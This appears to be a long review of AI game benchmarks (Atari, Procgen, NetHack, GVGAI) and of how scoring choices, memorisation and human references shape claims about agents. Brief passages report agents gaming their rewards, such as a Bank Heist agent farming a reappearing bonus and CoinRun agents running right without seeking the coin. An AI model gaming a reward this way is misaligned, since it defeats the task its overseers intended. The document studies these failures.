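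Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, 390 times as many frames as DQN trained on. Many copies of the game ran in parallel, so the actual training time was much shorter.

MuZero still had a higher mean score than Agent57 (5,662 against 4,766) and a higher median (2,382 against 1,933). Badia and colleagues therefore emphasised a capped mean, which counts any score above 100 as 100. On this measure Agent57 scored 100 and MuZero about 90, because MuZero did no better than random play in games such as Venture. A capped mean is useful for judging whether an agent can cope with every game, but it hides all differences above the human reference.

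Badia and colleagues took each game's score from the best point in training. Machado and colleagues had already objected to this practice because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high and doesn't show whether the agent keeps its skill. Agent57 probably still deserves its place in the record, but its margin on the weakest games was small enough for this scoring choice to matter.

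Later work greatly reduced the training needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that scored about 41,000 points in Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion frames, less than half the human reference score of 7,128.

### Replaying memorised moves

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, and in the original ALE each game started in the same state. The same series of actions therefore always led to the same result, so an agent could rely on memorised moves, as in the Mario contest's Learning track.

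Machado and colleagues showed how far this could go with a program they called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. It never needs to work out what is on the screen. In an earlier test, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To prevent this, they introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the ALE has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. A memorised series of actions soon no longer matches what is happening in the game, while an agent that reacts to the screen can correct itself. After 50 million frames without sticky actions, the Brute scored 6,909 in Asterix and DQN scored 3,501. With sticky actions, the Brute fell to 308 and DQN only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the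 Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148, and DQN stayed at about 680.

Some researchers had tried the milder remedy of starting each episode with a random number of idle frames. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in some games, and that a program like the Brute still does well because everything after the start is predictable.

DQN's results suggest that it did not rely heavily on memorised moves. *Dopamine* (2018), a Google research framework that turns sticky actions on by default, also reports that they usually lower scores but leave Rainbow ahead of DQN. The full set of corrections had a larger effect. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions available in every game, and no signal when the player lost a life, its median score, measured against world records, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop was nearly as large as the improvement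 from DQN to Rainbow.

Sticky actions vary a game's timing but not its layouts, so an agent can still learn where every ladder in Montezuma's Revenge is. Some researchers have therefore tested agents on altered versions of the games, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

### A modest human reference

Whether an agent counts as superhuman depends on which human it is compared with. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner averaged 156 points, random play 108 and their best learning agent 665, which gives the agent a normalised score of 1,160. The reference scores that DeepMind published with DQN came from a professional games tester, who averaged 42,055 in Seaquest. Normalised against the tester, 665 points gives a score of only 1.4. The comparison is rough because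 the playing conditions differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain an 800-fold difference.

Toromanoff and colleagues thought even the professional was too easy to beat, so they replaced the reference with world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400 and the mean about 99,300. They then tested their strongest agent, an improved version of Rainbow called Rainbow-IQN. In the median game, it got only 3.1% of the way from random play to the record, but it beat the record in four games.

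Toromanoff and colleagues also had to change the time limit. Record holders had often played for hours, while researchers stopped their agents after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends almost entirely on how long it is allowed to play. The team removed the limit and ended a game only after five minutes without a reward. Some agents had found ways to score forever without making progress. In Bank Heist, for example, the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly, because it reappeared whenever the agent changed level.

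World records are a demanding standard, since each is the best result of many dedicated players over decades. If the median record is 4,400 on the usual scale, the professional tester was only about 2.3% of the way to the record in the median game. Rainbow-IQN's 3.1% is therefore roughly what a competent person achieves. The correction shows that it was wrong to call these agents "superhuman", but not that they played badly.

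The gap to the records has since narrowed. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the best agent, LBC, averaged 77% of the world record, with very high scores capped. Rainbow-IQN's comparable average was 31%.

### Two hours of play

After Agent57, more training on the same games could prove little, and it took a lot of computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor (GPU) for each game, or more than a year for the full set. A person can learn to play most of these games tolerably well in an afternoon.

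Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed Atari 100k in 2019, together with an agent called SimPLe. The benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames. That is 1.85 hours of play, or one five-hundredth of the usual 200 million frames. It uses 26 games, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes as not needing advanced exploration or memory. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are not among them.

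Short training meant that repeating an experiment took less compute, but researchers still usually did only three to five runs per game. Two runs of the same method can end very differently, depending on what the agent happens to discover early. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this mattered by training five well-known agents 100 times on each of the 26 games, then drawing small samples of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

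The published medians were often far from the medians over 100 runs. One agent, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although its published score was lower. Getting a reasonably certain median would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most researchers can manage. Differences in scoring made comparisons even less reliable. The score reported for a third agent, CURL, was its best result during training, while DER's was its final result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER did far better than CURL.

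*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended reporting a range of plausible values with every average and using the interquartile mean, which needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. Many later papers have done both, which makes recent comparisons more trustworthy but can't correct for differences in the test itself. For example, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) still runs Atari 100k without sticky actions.

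### Where the scores stand

SimPLe had a mean of 33 on Atari 100k. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* listed several agents above 100, with DIAMOND the highest at 146. These agents learn a simulator of the game from their two hours of play and then practise inside it. However, the means overstate how well they do on a typical game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives DIAMOND a median of only 37 and an interquartile mean of 64.

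BBF, a 2023 descendant of DQN, does better. It uses a much larger network and trains on each piece of experience many more times. Chen and colleagues give it a mean of 225, a median of 92 and an interquartile mean of 105, and report a higher median and interquartile mean for their own method. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks and raised the interquartile mean from 84 to 96. Both figures are below BBF's published 105 because the team, to save computing power, trained on each piece of experience a quarter as often as BBF's best setup does.

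After two hours of practice, the leading agents play about as well as the human reference, at least on the middle half of results. They use more computation to make up for their limited experience. DQN updates its network once every four actions, while BBF's best-performing configuration updates eight times per action. DIAMOND takes 75 hours on one GPU to learn Breakout from less than two hours of play.

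The hard games remain hard when training is limited. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested agents on ten games that had slowed progress, with sticky actions and 200 million frames. Their agent, Wayfarer, teaches itself routines, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and can then choose a whole routine as a single action. Its interquartile mean was 65, and in Pitfall! none of the agents tested, including Wayfarer, scored above zero. Agent57 had passed the human reference on all ten games in 2020, but with up to 390 times as much experience.

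Whether all this revived the benchmark depends on what people want from it. Some games are saturated, such as Boxing, where Agent57 and MEME both score above 99 out of a possible 100. But in most games the human reference score is not the maximum, so passing it did not saturate Atari as a whole, as Akhtar and colleagues define saturation. The benchmark did gain a new use as a measure of how fast a method learns. Atari 100k scores have risen several times over since SimPLe, and scores on the hard games after limited training still distinguish good methods from better ones.

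The change did much less for claims of generality. BBF reached the human reference about four years after Atari 100k appeared, slightly less than the five years between DQN and Agent57. As Chen and colleagues note, agents also train and are tested on identical layouts. The two-hour limit covers only the agent's own practice. Feigenbaum and colleagues, for example, kept nearly all of BBF's published settings, which its developers had worked out for this benchmark. Researchers could cut the limit again, to 20 minutes, and probably get several more years of progress out of the same 26 games, but they would still have developed their methods with those games in view.

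## New levels of a known game: measuring the generalisation gap

Atari agents train and are tested on the same layouts, so their scores can't show how they would do on new ones. The General Video Game AI competition is best known for testing planners on unseen games, but in 2018 its track for learning agents tested them on new levels of three games that entrants knew in advance. Entrants could train for as long as they liked on two levels of each game, and the organisers kept three more levels of each secret. The agents had no forward model, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

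Perez-Liebana and colleagues report these scores on the secret levels of the first game:

| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritised duelling DQN, a variant | 36.8 | −1 | −2 |
| A2C, another learning method | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Winning entry | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random play | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, a planner with a simulator | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

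Level 3 closely resembled one of the training levels, and DQN outscored even the planner on it. On level 4, the planner did better than it had on level 3, but DQN did worse than random play. Both scored poorly on level 5, which was probably just harder, so DQN's low score there is weaker evidence than its level 4 score that it had failed to learn the game.

These scores show that an agent can play one unseen level very well and the next no better than chance, so it matters how much the test levels differ from the training levels. But three levels are far too few to show how DQN would do on average. The other two games add little evidence, because only the planner scored any points in the second, and the organisers did not run the deep learning agents on the third because its levels had different screen sizes. The track drew two entries, both from one group in Frankfurt. The winner outscored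 random play on only two of the six secret levels in the first and third games.

### A number for the difference

The generalisation gap measures how much worse an agent does on new levels:

gap(n) = S_train(n) − S_test(n)

The generalisation gap is S_train(n) − S_test(n), where n is the number of training levels, S_train(n) is the agent's average score on them, and S_test(n) is its average score on fresh levels of the same kind. In the standard experiment, researchers train several agents, giving each a different number of levels but the same total amount of practice. They then stop the learning and test each agent on fresh levels. An agent trained on few levels can do well in training by memorising them, but it will then do badly on the test. With more levels, memorising becomes harder and less useful, so the gap should shrink.

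A small gap isn't necessarily good, since random play has a gap of about zero. The test score matters as well.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained A2C agents on a simplified Zelda game, in which the player must collect a key and leave through a door without dying. The game has five human-designed levels. An agent trained only on the first level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points there. On the other four it averaged −0.37, slightly worse than random play, so its gap was about 7.3 points. Another agent, trained on four levels, averaged 7.4 on those and 1.9 on the fifth, a gap of 5.5. The fifth level was learnable, since an agent trained only on it scored 5.9.

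### CoinRun and Procgen

Four levels were clearly too few. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tried to find how many would be enough. They designed CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an algorithm builds each level from a number called a seed. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. Only the coin earns a reward, but researchers later found that some agents had learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

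The team trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Each agent used the same type of network as DQN and trained for 256 million steps, after which the team measured its scores over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The ninth agent played about two million levels. If the other agents played about as many episodes, the agent with 100 levels attempted each level some 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels attempted each about 125 times.

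Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and the generalisation gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on the test. Earlier work had used far fewer levels, which suggests that much of it measured agents that were still partly memorising.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered over larger levels. Agents again overfitted when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, agents trained on more levels also scored higher in training, which is surprising because in image recognition, adding examples usually makes the training set harder to fit. The larger sets probably included enough easy levels for the agents to learn skills that they then needed on the hard ones.

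OpenAI then extended the design to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. It released the games in December 2019 and published the conference paper in 2020. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. A competition at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used Procgen to compare learning algorithms. Entrants submitted their training code and the organisers ran it, so nobody could submit an agent that had simply been trained for longer. Some of the games the organisers used were ones that the entrants had not seen.

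### What reduced the gap

The obvious way to reduce overfitting is to train on more levels, which an algorithm can generate with almost no effort. Cobbe and colleagues also looked for other ways by keeping the training set at 500 levels, where agents overfitted badly, and changing how the agents learned.

They tried several methods that researchers in image recognition use routinely. One is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the error that training minimises:

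error + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights in the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising large weights makes it harder for the network to fit the peculiarities of particular levels. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the network can't rely on a few units to recognise a level. Both methods reduced the gap, but dropout reduced it less.

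The team augmented the data by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours, which presumably stopped agents from identifying a level by one patch of scenery. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using averages over the current batch of examples, also raised test scores significantly. Combining L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so they may all address the same weakness.

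Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used these fairly ordinary methods. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because the methods show no benefit when an agent is tested on the levels it trained on. Testing this way had also hidden the generalisation gap itself.

Randomness helped more than any of these methods. The team either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded it for varying its choices. Both probably disrupt memorised routes, as sticky actions do on Atari. But Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments with generated mazes in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorisation, so randomness is not a reliable substitute for new levels.

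Larger networks also did better on new levels, whatever the size of the training set. This is slightly unexpected, since a larger network has more capacity to memorise. The gains levelled off as the networks grew, and training became much slower.

Justesen and colleagues changed the difficulty of the levels instead. In their progressive training, difficulty was set on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0, rising by 0.01 whenever the agent won and falling by 0.01 whenever it lost. In Frogs, a copy of the arcade game Frogger, agents that trained only on the hardest levels never learned to win, because they rarely reached the goal by accident and so had almost no reward to learn from. Agents trained with progressive difficulty won 57% of their games on new levels of full difficulty. But in Boulderdash, a digging game, the progressively trained agents started losing at a difficulty of 0.2 and so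 never practised on anything harder. On the hardest levels they scored 4.9, compared with 8.3 for agents that had trained on such levels from the start.

### Levels from another designer

In all these experiments on generated levels, the same generator made both the training and the test levels. An agent can therefore close the generalisation gap and still depend on patterns specific to that generator. The Zelda generator, for example, builds a maze, removes some walls at random, and puts the key and the door far from the player. An agent can learn to rely on this arrangement, which human-designed levels may not follow.

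Justesen and colleagues therefore also tested their agents on human-designed levels. The figures below are shares of the maximum score, averaged over the test levels. They come from the progressive agents in Zelda and Frogs, and from agents trained at full difficulty in the other two games.

| Game | Fresh generated levels, full difficulty | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
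| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

In Frogs, the agents had learned a real skill but could not use it at all on the human levels. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, performance barely dropped, although that result comes from a single training run. An agent's performance on human levels seems to depend mostly on how closely the generated levels resemble them. The generalisation gap does not measure this, because its formula compares performance on levels of the same kind.

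Other contests of the period also used hidden levels. Agents in the Visual Doom AI Competition played a first-person shooter on maps they had not seen, and OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest used unseen levels in the style of the Sonic the Hedgehog games. People designed the levels for both contests. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge, which the games company Unity ran in 2019, agents climbed a tower with algorithmically generated floors.

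A more important difference between OpenAI's Sonic benchmark and CoinRun is that Sonic agents could practise on a test level for a million steps, whereas CoinRun agents had to play each test level without further learning. A Sonic score therefore combines an agent's initial skill with how quickly it adapts. An agent with no useful skill at the start could still do fairly well if it learned quickly.

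### Small changes to Atari games

Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes and difficulty settings that changed the speed, appearance or visibility of objects. Commercial designers, rather than AI researchers, created both the games and these settings. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames each, then tested it in other modes and difficulty settings without further training. Some of these settings slightly change the rules as well as the layout, so the test goes a little beyond new levels.

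For comparison, they trained DQN agents from scratch on each altered version. They also trained agents on the default version with dropout and L2 regularisation, and tested them with and without 50 million frames of retraining on the altered game. The table gives six of the nine altered versions.

| Altered version | Default training only | Default training, regularised | From scratch | Regularised, then retrained |
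|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

In Freeway, the plainest case, the player moves a chicken across a road while avoiding cars. DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, close to the best possible score. When some cars sped up and slowed down, it scored half that, although the screen looked the same. A person who had learned to go up when the way was clear would hardly notice the change. In the versions with heavier traffic, DQN's score rose early in training and then fell while it was still improving on the default version, a typical sign of overfitting.

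In Hero, a game about rescuing miners from caves, the default agent could reach the third or fourth level, but its performance collapsed when it started at the fifth, which adds few new elements. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes. These ALE tests used sticky actions, but that precaution was not enough to make DQN learn the games flexibly.

Regularisation improved most of the scores, but usually left them well below the scores of agents trained on the altered version. It helped much more when the agents could retrain. In four of the six rows, the regularised agent with 50 million frames of retraining beat an agent that had trained for 100 million frames on the altered version alone. The network had apparently learned features that were useful in both versions, even though its policy worked only in one. A Sonic-style test can detect this partial transfer because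 it allows retraining.

### NetHack: new dungeons, old rules

NetHack is much larger than any of these games. The player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and carries it back out. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps, and most people who win have studied other players' extensive guides.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. Each finalist played 4,096 games in the last round. The organisers varied the character, so an agent might play a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, in one game and a Tourist, a weak one, in the next. They gave separate prizes for agents with and without neural networks to encourage direct competition between the two approaches.

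No agent won a game. The three best entries were all hand-written programs, and the best of them had a median score nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH itself relied on hand-written rules for most decisions and used a trained network only for fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a ratio of more than four, probably because it compares the hand-written programs with purely neural ones.

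The winner, AutoAscend, consisted of many strategies with conditions for switching between them. It explored until it detected a monster, then fought, stopping to heal in an emergency. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions with a formula and took the highest-scoring one. It ate fresh corpses that were safe, then rations if it was hungry. If it was about to faint, it prayed, unless it had already prayed in the last 500 turns.

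All of these rules hold in every dungeon, so a new dungeon prevents an agent from memorising where the stairs are but doesn't change how prayer or hunger works. The developers had read about the game and could write that knowledge directly into the program. The learning agents had to discover it from rare rewards that often came long after the actions that earned them, and Hambro and colleagues note that nobody had a good way of giving them the guides. The result is good evidence that hand-written programs played NetHack better in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence about which approach copes better with an unfamiliar game, because AutoAscend's most useful knowledge was about NetHack.

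Entrants also tuned their programs to the scoring rule. Because the median depended on how the weaker characters did, some programs stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where monsters are less dangerous. Many of their characters starved, since food runs out unless the player explores. Other programs stopped playing once they had passed a certain score, to save time for the remaining games. AutoAscend's median of 5,300 was only just above a beginner's score, although about 1 in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

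Piterbarg and colleagues later had AutoAscend play many games, recorded which strategy it was following at each point, and trained neural networks on the recordings. Their best agent, which also practised in the game itself, improved on the median of earlier neural agents by 25%. Among agents that learned from recordings alone, the improvement was 127%. The best agent still performed worse than the best hand-written programs, and larger networks and datasets were not enough to close the gap.

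Generated levels are also new only to a player who can't predict them. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes how a program called SWAGGINZZZ, playing as a Tourist, won an earlier version of NetHack in 2019 by working out the game's random numbers in advance and manipulating them. The developers quickly closed the loophole.

### Language models in the dungeon

Language models have been trained on text about NetHack, which removes one of the disadvantages the learning agents had in 2021. For some years this helped them surprisingly little. Most recent results use the progression score from BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a model reaches. BALROG's developers converted these into the chance that a person who had got that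 far would go on to win. A score of 2% therefore means that about 1 in 50 human games that got that far ended in a win, not that the model completed 2% of the game.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that chose one basic command at a time, such as a single step, and the models averaged 0.69%. When given 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting the nearest monster, the same models averaged 1.98%. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them. The skills also cut the cost of a game by 86%, because the models had to make far fewer decisions.

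As in the 2021 contest, hand-written knowledge of NetHack made a large difference. But the skills only carried out local tasks, and the model still had to decide which to use and when. The skills also could not cover every situation. When the team removed some of them, performance generally dropped less for models that could also use basic commands than for models that had only the skills.

Newer models have gone much further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single game on BALROG's public leaderboard, played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.61%. The paper's harness keeps a complete log of the game, which the model can search by writing code. GPT-5.6 scored 25.66% in its best first game with this harness. Over ten series of five games each, the best game in a series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and the highest score was 40.8%.

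However, the five games in a series all started from the same seed, so the model could use the log to avoid repeating a mistake, which would help in any dungeon, or to remember what lay behind a particular door, which would help only in that one. The 25.66% came before the model had any log of earlier games, so it is the better measure of how the model handled a new dungeon, although it is also the best of several attempts.

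GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that it played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no language model had won before. In January, Kenny had thought that a win would require a carefully hand-made harness. Kenny's own harness, Glyphbox, came with ready-made pathfinding and exploration, and Fox and colleagues report that its best result in 37 games with GPT-5.2 was 12.56%. For the winning run, the model wrote its own harness, including programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes.

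Neither memorised layouts nor hand-coded knowledge easily explains this win. But the model knew a great deal about NetHack from its training, and Kenny let it consult the game's source code. That may be fair, since human players also read the source code, but this knowledge makes the win a poor test of how the model would handle an undocumented game. One win in three attempts also gives only a rough idea of its success rate, and Valkyries are among the easiest characters.

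Ryan and colleagues, of the software-testing company Antithesis, make the same complaint about all earlier wins by programs and models, attributing them to lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their own search system finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of seeds. But like the Brute on Atari, it can try many continuations from the same position and keep the one that works. Its success rate measures the share of dungeons in which it can find a winning path, which is likely to be much higher than the share a player would win without taking back moves.

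## Competitions on games the entrants had never seen

Every NetHack dungeon follows the same rules, so AutoAscend's developers could write what they knew about prayer and hunger into their program. Two series of competitions made such preparation much harder by changing the games themselves. The International General Game Playing Competition used board games and puzzles, and gave programs the rules just before play began. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) used simple arcade games. Its agents were not given the rules, but in the main contests they could try out moves in a simulator.

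### Rules that arrive with the game

In General Game Playing, the organisers write each game in the Game Description Language, a simple form of logic. For tic-tac-toe, the main statements are, in words:

- The players are White and Black.
- At the start, all nine cells are blank and it is White's turn.
- A player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn.
- If White marks a blank cell, the cell contains an X in the next position.
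- The game ends when either player has a line of three or no cell is blank.
- A player with a line gets 100 points and the other gets 0. If neither has a line, both get 50.

The full description takes fewer than 50 lines, while chess needs several hundred, according to Genesereth and Björnsson. A program can deduce from these statements which moves are legal and what position each move leads to, so it can look ahead. But the statements don't specify which unfinished positions are good, and most games are too large to search to the end.

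According to IEEE Spectrum, programs had 5 or 10 minutes to analyse an unfamiliar game and then one minute per move. Many of the games were variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or nine games of tic-tac-toe played in parallel.

The first entrants relied on rules of thumb that make some sense in most games, such as keeping many moves available or leaving the opponent few. Cluneplayer won in 2005 by playing practice games during the analysis time and using the results to decide how much weight to give each rule. This method failed badly in the last game of the 2006 final, a version of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent, and the best way it found to do that was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to take any back.

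Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need such rules of thumb, because it evaluates positions by simulated play. CadiaPlayer used it to win in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and almost every program had adopted some version by 2013. In demonstration matches between each year's winner and a person, the person won the first and the programs won all the others up to 2012. Other champions, according to a list kept by UNSW, an Australian university, include Fluxplayer (2006), Ary (2009 and 2010), TurboTurtle (2011 and 2013) and Sancho (2014). The annual contests stopped after 2016.

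Genesereth and Björnsson admitted that the field's techniques were not yet widely used outside it. They also described two harder versions of the problem. In one, players would have to infer the rules from examples of play alone. In the other, players would have sensors, controls and a meter showing how well they were doing, and would know nothing else about the world. Genesereth and Björnsson did not expect anyone to work on the second version soon, but DQN's Atari results came fairly close to it within two years. However, DQN needed weeks of play on each game.

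More recently, Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test". An AI gets the rules of a strategy game in plain English when play begins, and it fails if it breaks any of them.

### Arcade games without the rules

GVGAI's organisers wrote their games in the Video Game Description Language. Each description lists the game's object types and how they move, what happens when two types collide, and what ends the game. In a butterfly-catching game, for example, colliding with a butterfly might remove it and add points, and the game might end when no butterflies are left. A separate text file lays out each level, with one character for each square.

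The agents saw none of this. At each step, they received the score, the available actions, and the position and type of every object, with types identified only by numbers. An agent could find out whether objects of type 5 were food or poison by moving into one in the simulator.

An agent had one second to prepare and then 40 milliseconds per move. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the software skipped its move, and if it took longer, it was disqualified from that game. Simulated games rarely ended in that time, so the organisers' sample Monte Carlo tree search agent looked ten moves ahead and used the score at that point.

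For the 2014 contest, the organisers made 30 games with five levels each and divided them into three sets of ten. Entrants received the training set with the software. The validation set stayed on a server, where entrants could test their agents before the deadline and see how they ranked without learning what the games were. Nobody could run an agent on the test set until the final evaluation, after which it became the validation set for the next contest.

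Although the test games were secret, every feature that Perez and colleagues tracked in them had already appeared in one of the other two sets. They had sorted the games by hand to spread features such as timers, enemies and collectable items as evenly as possible across the sets. A good result was therefore evidence of skill on new games of a known kind, which is the third of the four claims a Mario winner might make.

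### Ranking by points

Each agent played every test level ten times, for 50 plays per game and 500 in total. For each game, the organisers ranked the agents by number of wins, then by score, then by time taken. The top ten received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the agent with the most points across all games won the contest.

This system can produce a winner that loses most of its games. Suppose that four agents play three games, 50 times each:

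| Agent | Wins in game 1 | Wins in game 2 | Wins in game 3 | Total wins | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 150 | 18 + 18 + 18 = 54 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 5 | 55 of 150 | 25 + 12 + 15 = 52 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 0 | 55 of 150 | 15 + 25 + 12 = 52 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 50 | 55 of 150 | 12 + 15 + 25 = 52 |

Agent A wins the contest even though it comes first in no game and loses four plays out of five. Each of its rivals has completely mastered one game but plays the other two very badly.

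In 2014, an agent called JinJerry nearly won the competition despite coming first on only one of the ten test games. It earned points on all ten and finished second with 148 points. The winner, OLETS, scored 158, coming first on five games and earning nothing on two. An agent that pressed buttons at random came second on one of those two games and third on the other.

Perez and colleagues preferred points to total wins because they wanted to reward agents that did well across many games. For example, the entry IdealStandard, which specialised in finding paths to doors and collectable items, had the fourth-highest number of wins in the test but finished 13th. It earned 25 of its 39 points on a single game, which resembled a race to an exit. The system rewards breadth only relative to the other entrants, so first place doesn't show that an agent plays any of the games well.

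### The winners from 2014 to 2018

Perez-Liebana and colleagues list the winners of the eight single-player planning contests:

| Contest | Winner | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | OLETS | Tree search over series of actions |
| 2015, first | YOLOBOT | Heuristic search or Monte Carlo tree search, depending on the game |
| 2015, second | Return42 | A* in games without chance, random walks in the others |
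| 2015, third | YBCriber | Search that skips states containing nothing new |
| 2016, first | YOLOBOT | As before |
| 2016, second | MaastCTS2 | Monte Carlo tree search with eight additions |
| 2017 | YOLOBOT | As before |
| 2018 | YOLOBOT | As before |

In the two-player contests, ToVo2 won in 2016 and 2017, Number27 won a second contest in 2016, and an adaptation of OLETS won in 2018. These agents had to predict what the other player would do without being told whether that player was an opponent or a partner.

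OLETS, by Adrien Couëtoux, built a tree of possible action sequences but didn't store the positions they led to. This helped in games with chance, where the same actions can lead to different positions. The sample tree search stored the first outcome it reached and treated it as the only one, which could mislead the rest of the search. OLETS also added a small penalty for returning to a recently visited square, so it tended to explore when nothing else guided it. It learned nothing as it played, and did badly when a reward came long after the actions that earned it.

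YOLOBOT won half of the single-player contests. In *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search*, Joppen, Moneke and colleagues (2016) explain how their agent chooses between two search methods. At the start of a game, it stands still and uses the simulator to search for a complete series of moves that wins. If it finds a good enough one, it plays the moves back exactly. Like the Brute on Atari, this method relies on the same moves always having the same effects, so YOLOBOT looks for signs of chance and counts the presence of any other character as one. If it finds a sign of chance, or has used 75% of the available time without finding a good solution, it switches to Monte Carlo tree search.

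Both methods draw on records of what happened in earlier simulated collisions. YOLOBOT uses these records to predict which objects are worth approaching and to avoid pointless moves. When a simulated game ends in a loss, it goes back one step and tries up to four other moves, so that one poor final move doesn't make a promising path look bad.

### Half the games, and no best method

The winners of the first two years won about half their games on average. *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning*, by Perez-Liebana and Gaina, reports that YOLOBOT won between 41.6% and 63.8% of its games, depending on the set of games. The winners' results varied from game to game, and they hardly ever won some games.

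The 2014 results also show how performance changed from known games to unseen ones:

| Agent | Training games | Validation games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS, first | 80% | 48% | 51% |
| JinJerry, second | 66% | 28% | 43% |
| Sample tree search, third | 54% | 22% | 32% |
| LCU 14, last | 26% | 10% | 11% |
| Random play | 10% | 8% | 16% |

Overfitting does not explain the whole drop in win rates from training to test games. The organisers' sample tree search had almost no game-specific knowledge, yet its win rate also fell by about two-fifths, so the test games were probably harder for planners. LCU 14 is a likelier case of overfitting. Its rules were hand-written, some for specific training games. It won more than twice as often as random play on the training games, but only slightly more often on the validation games and less often on the test games.

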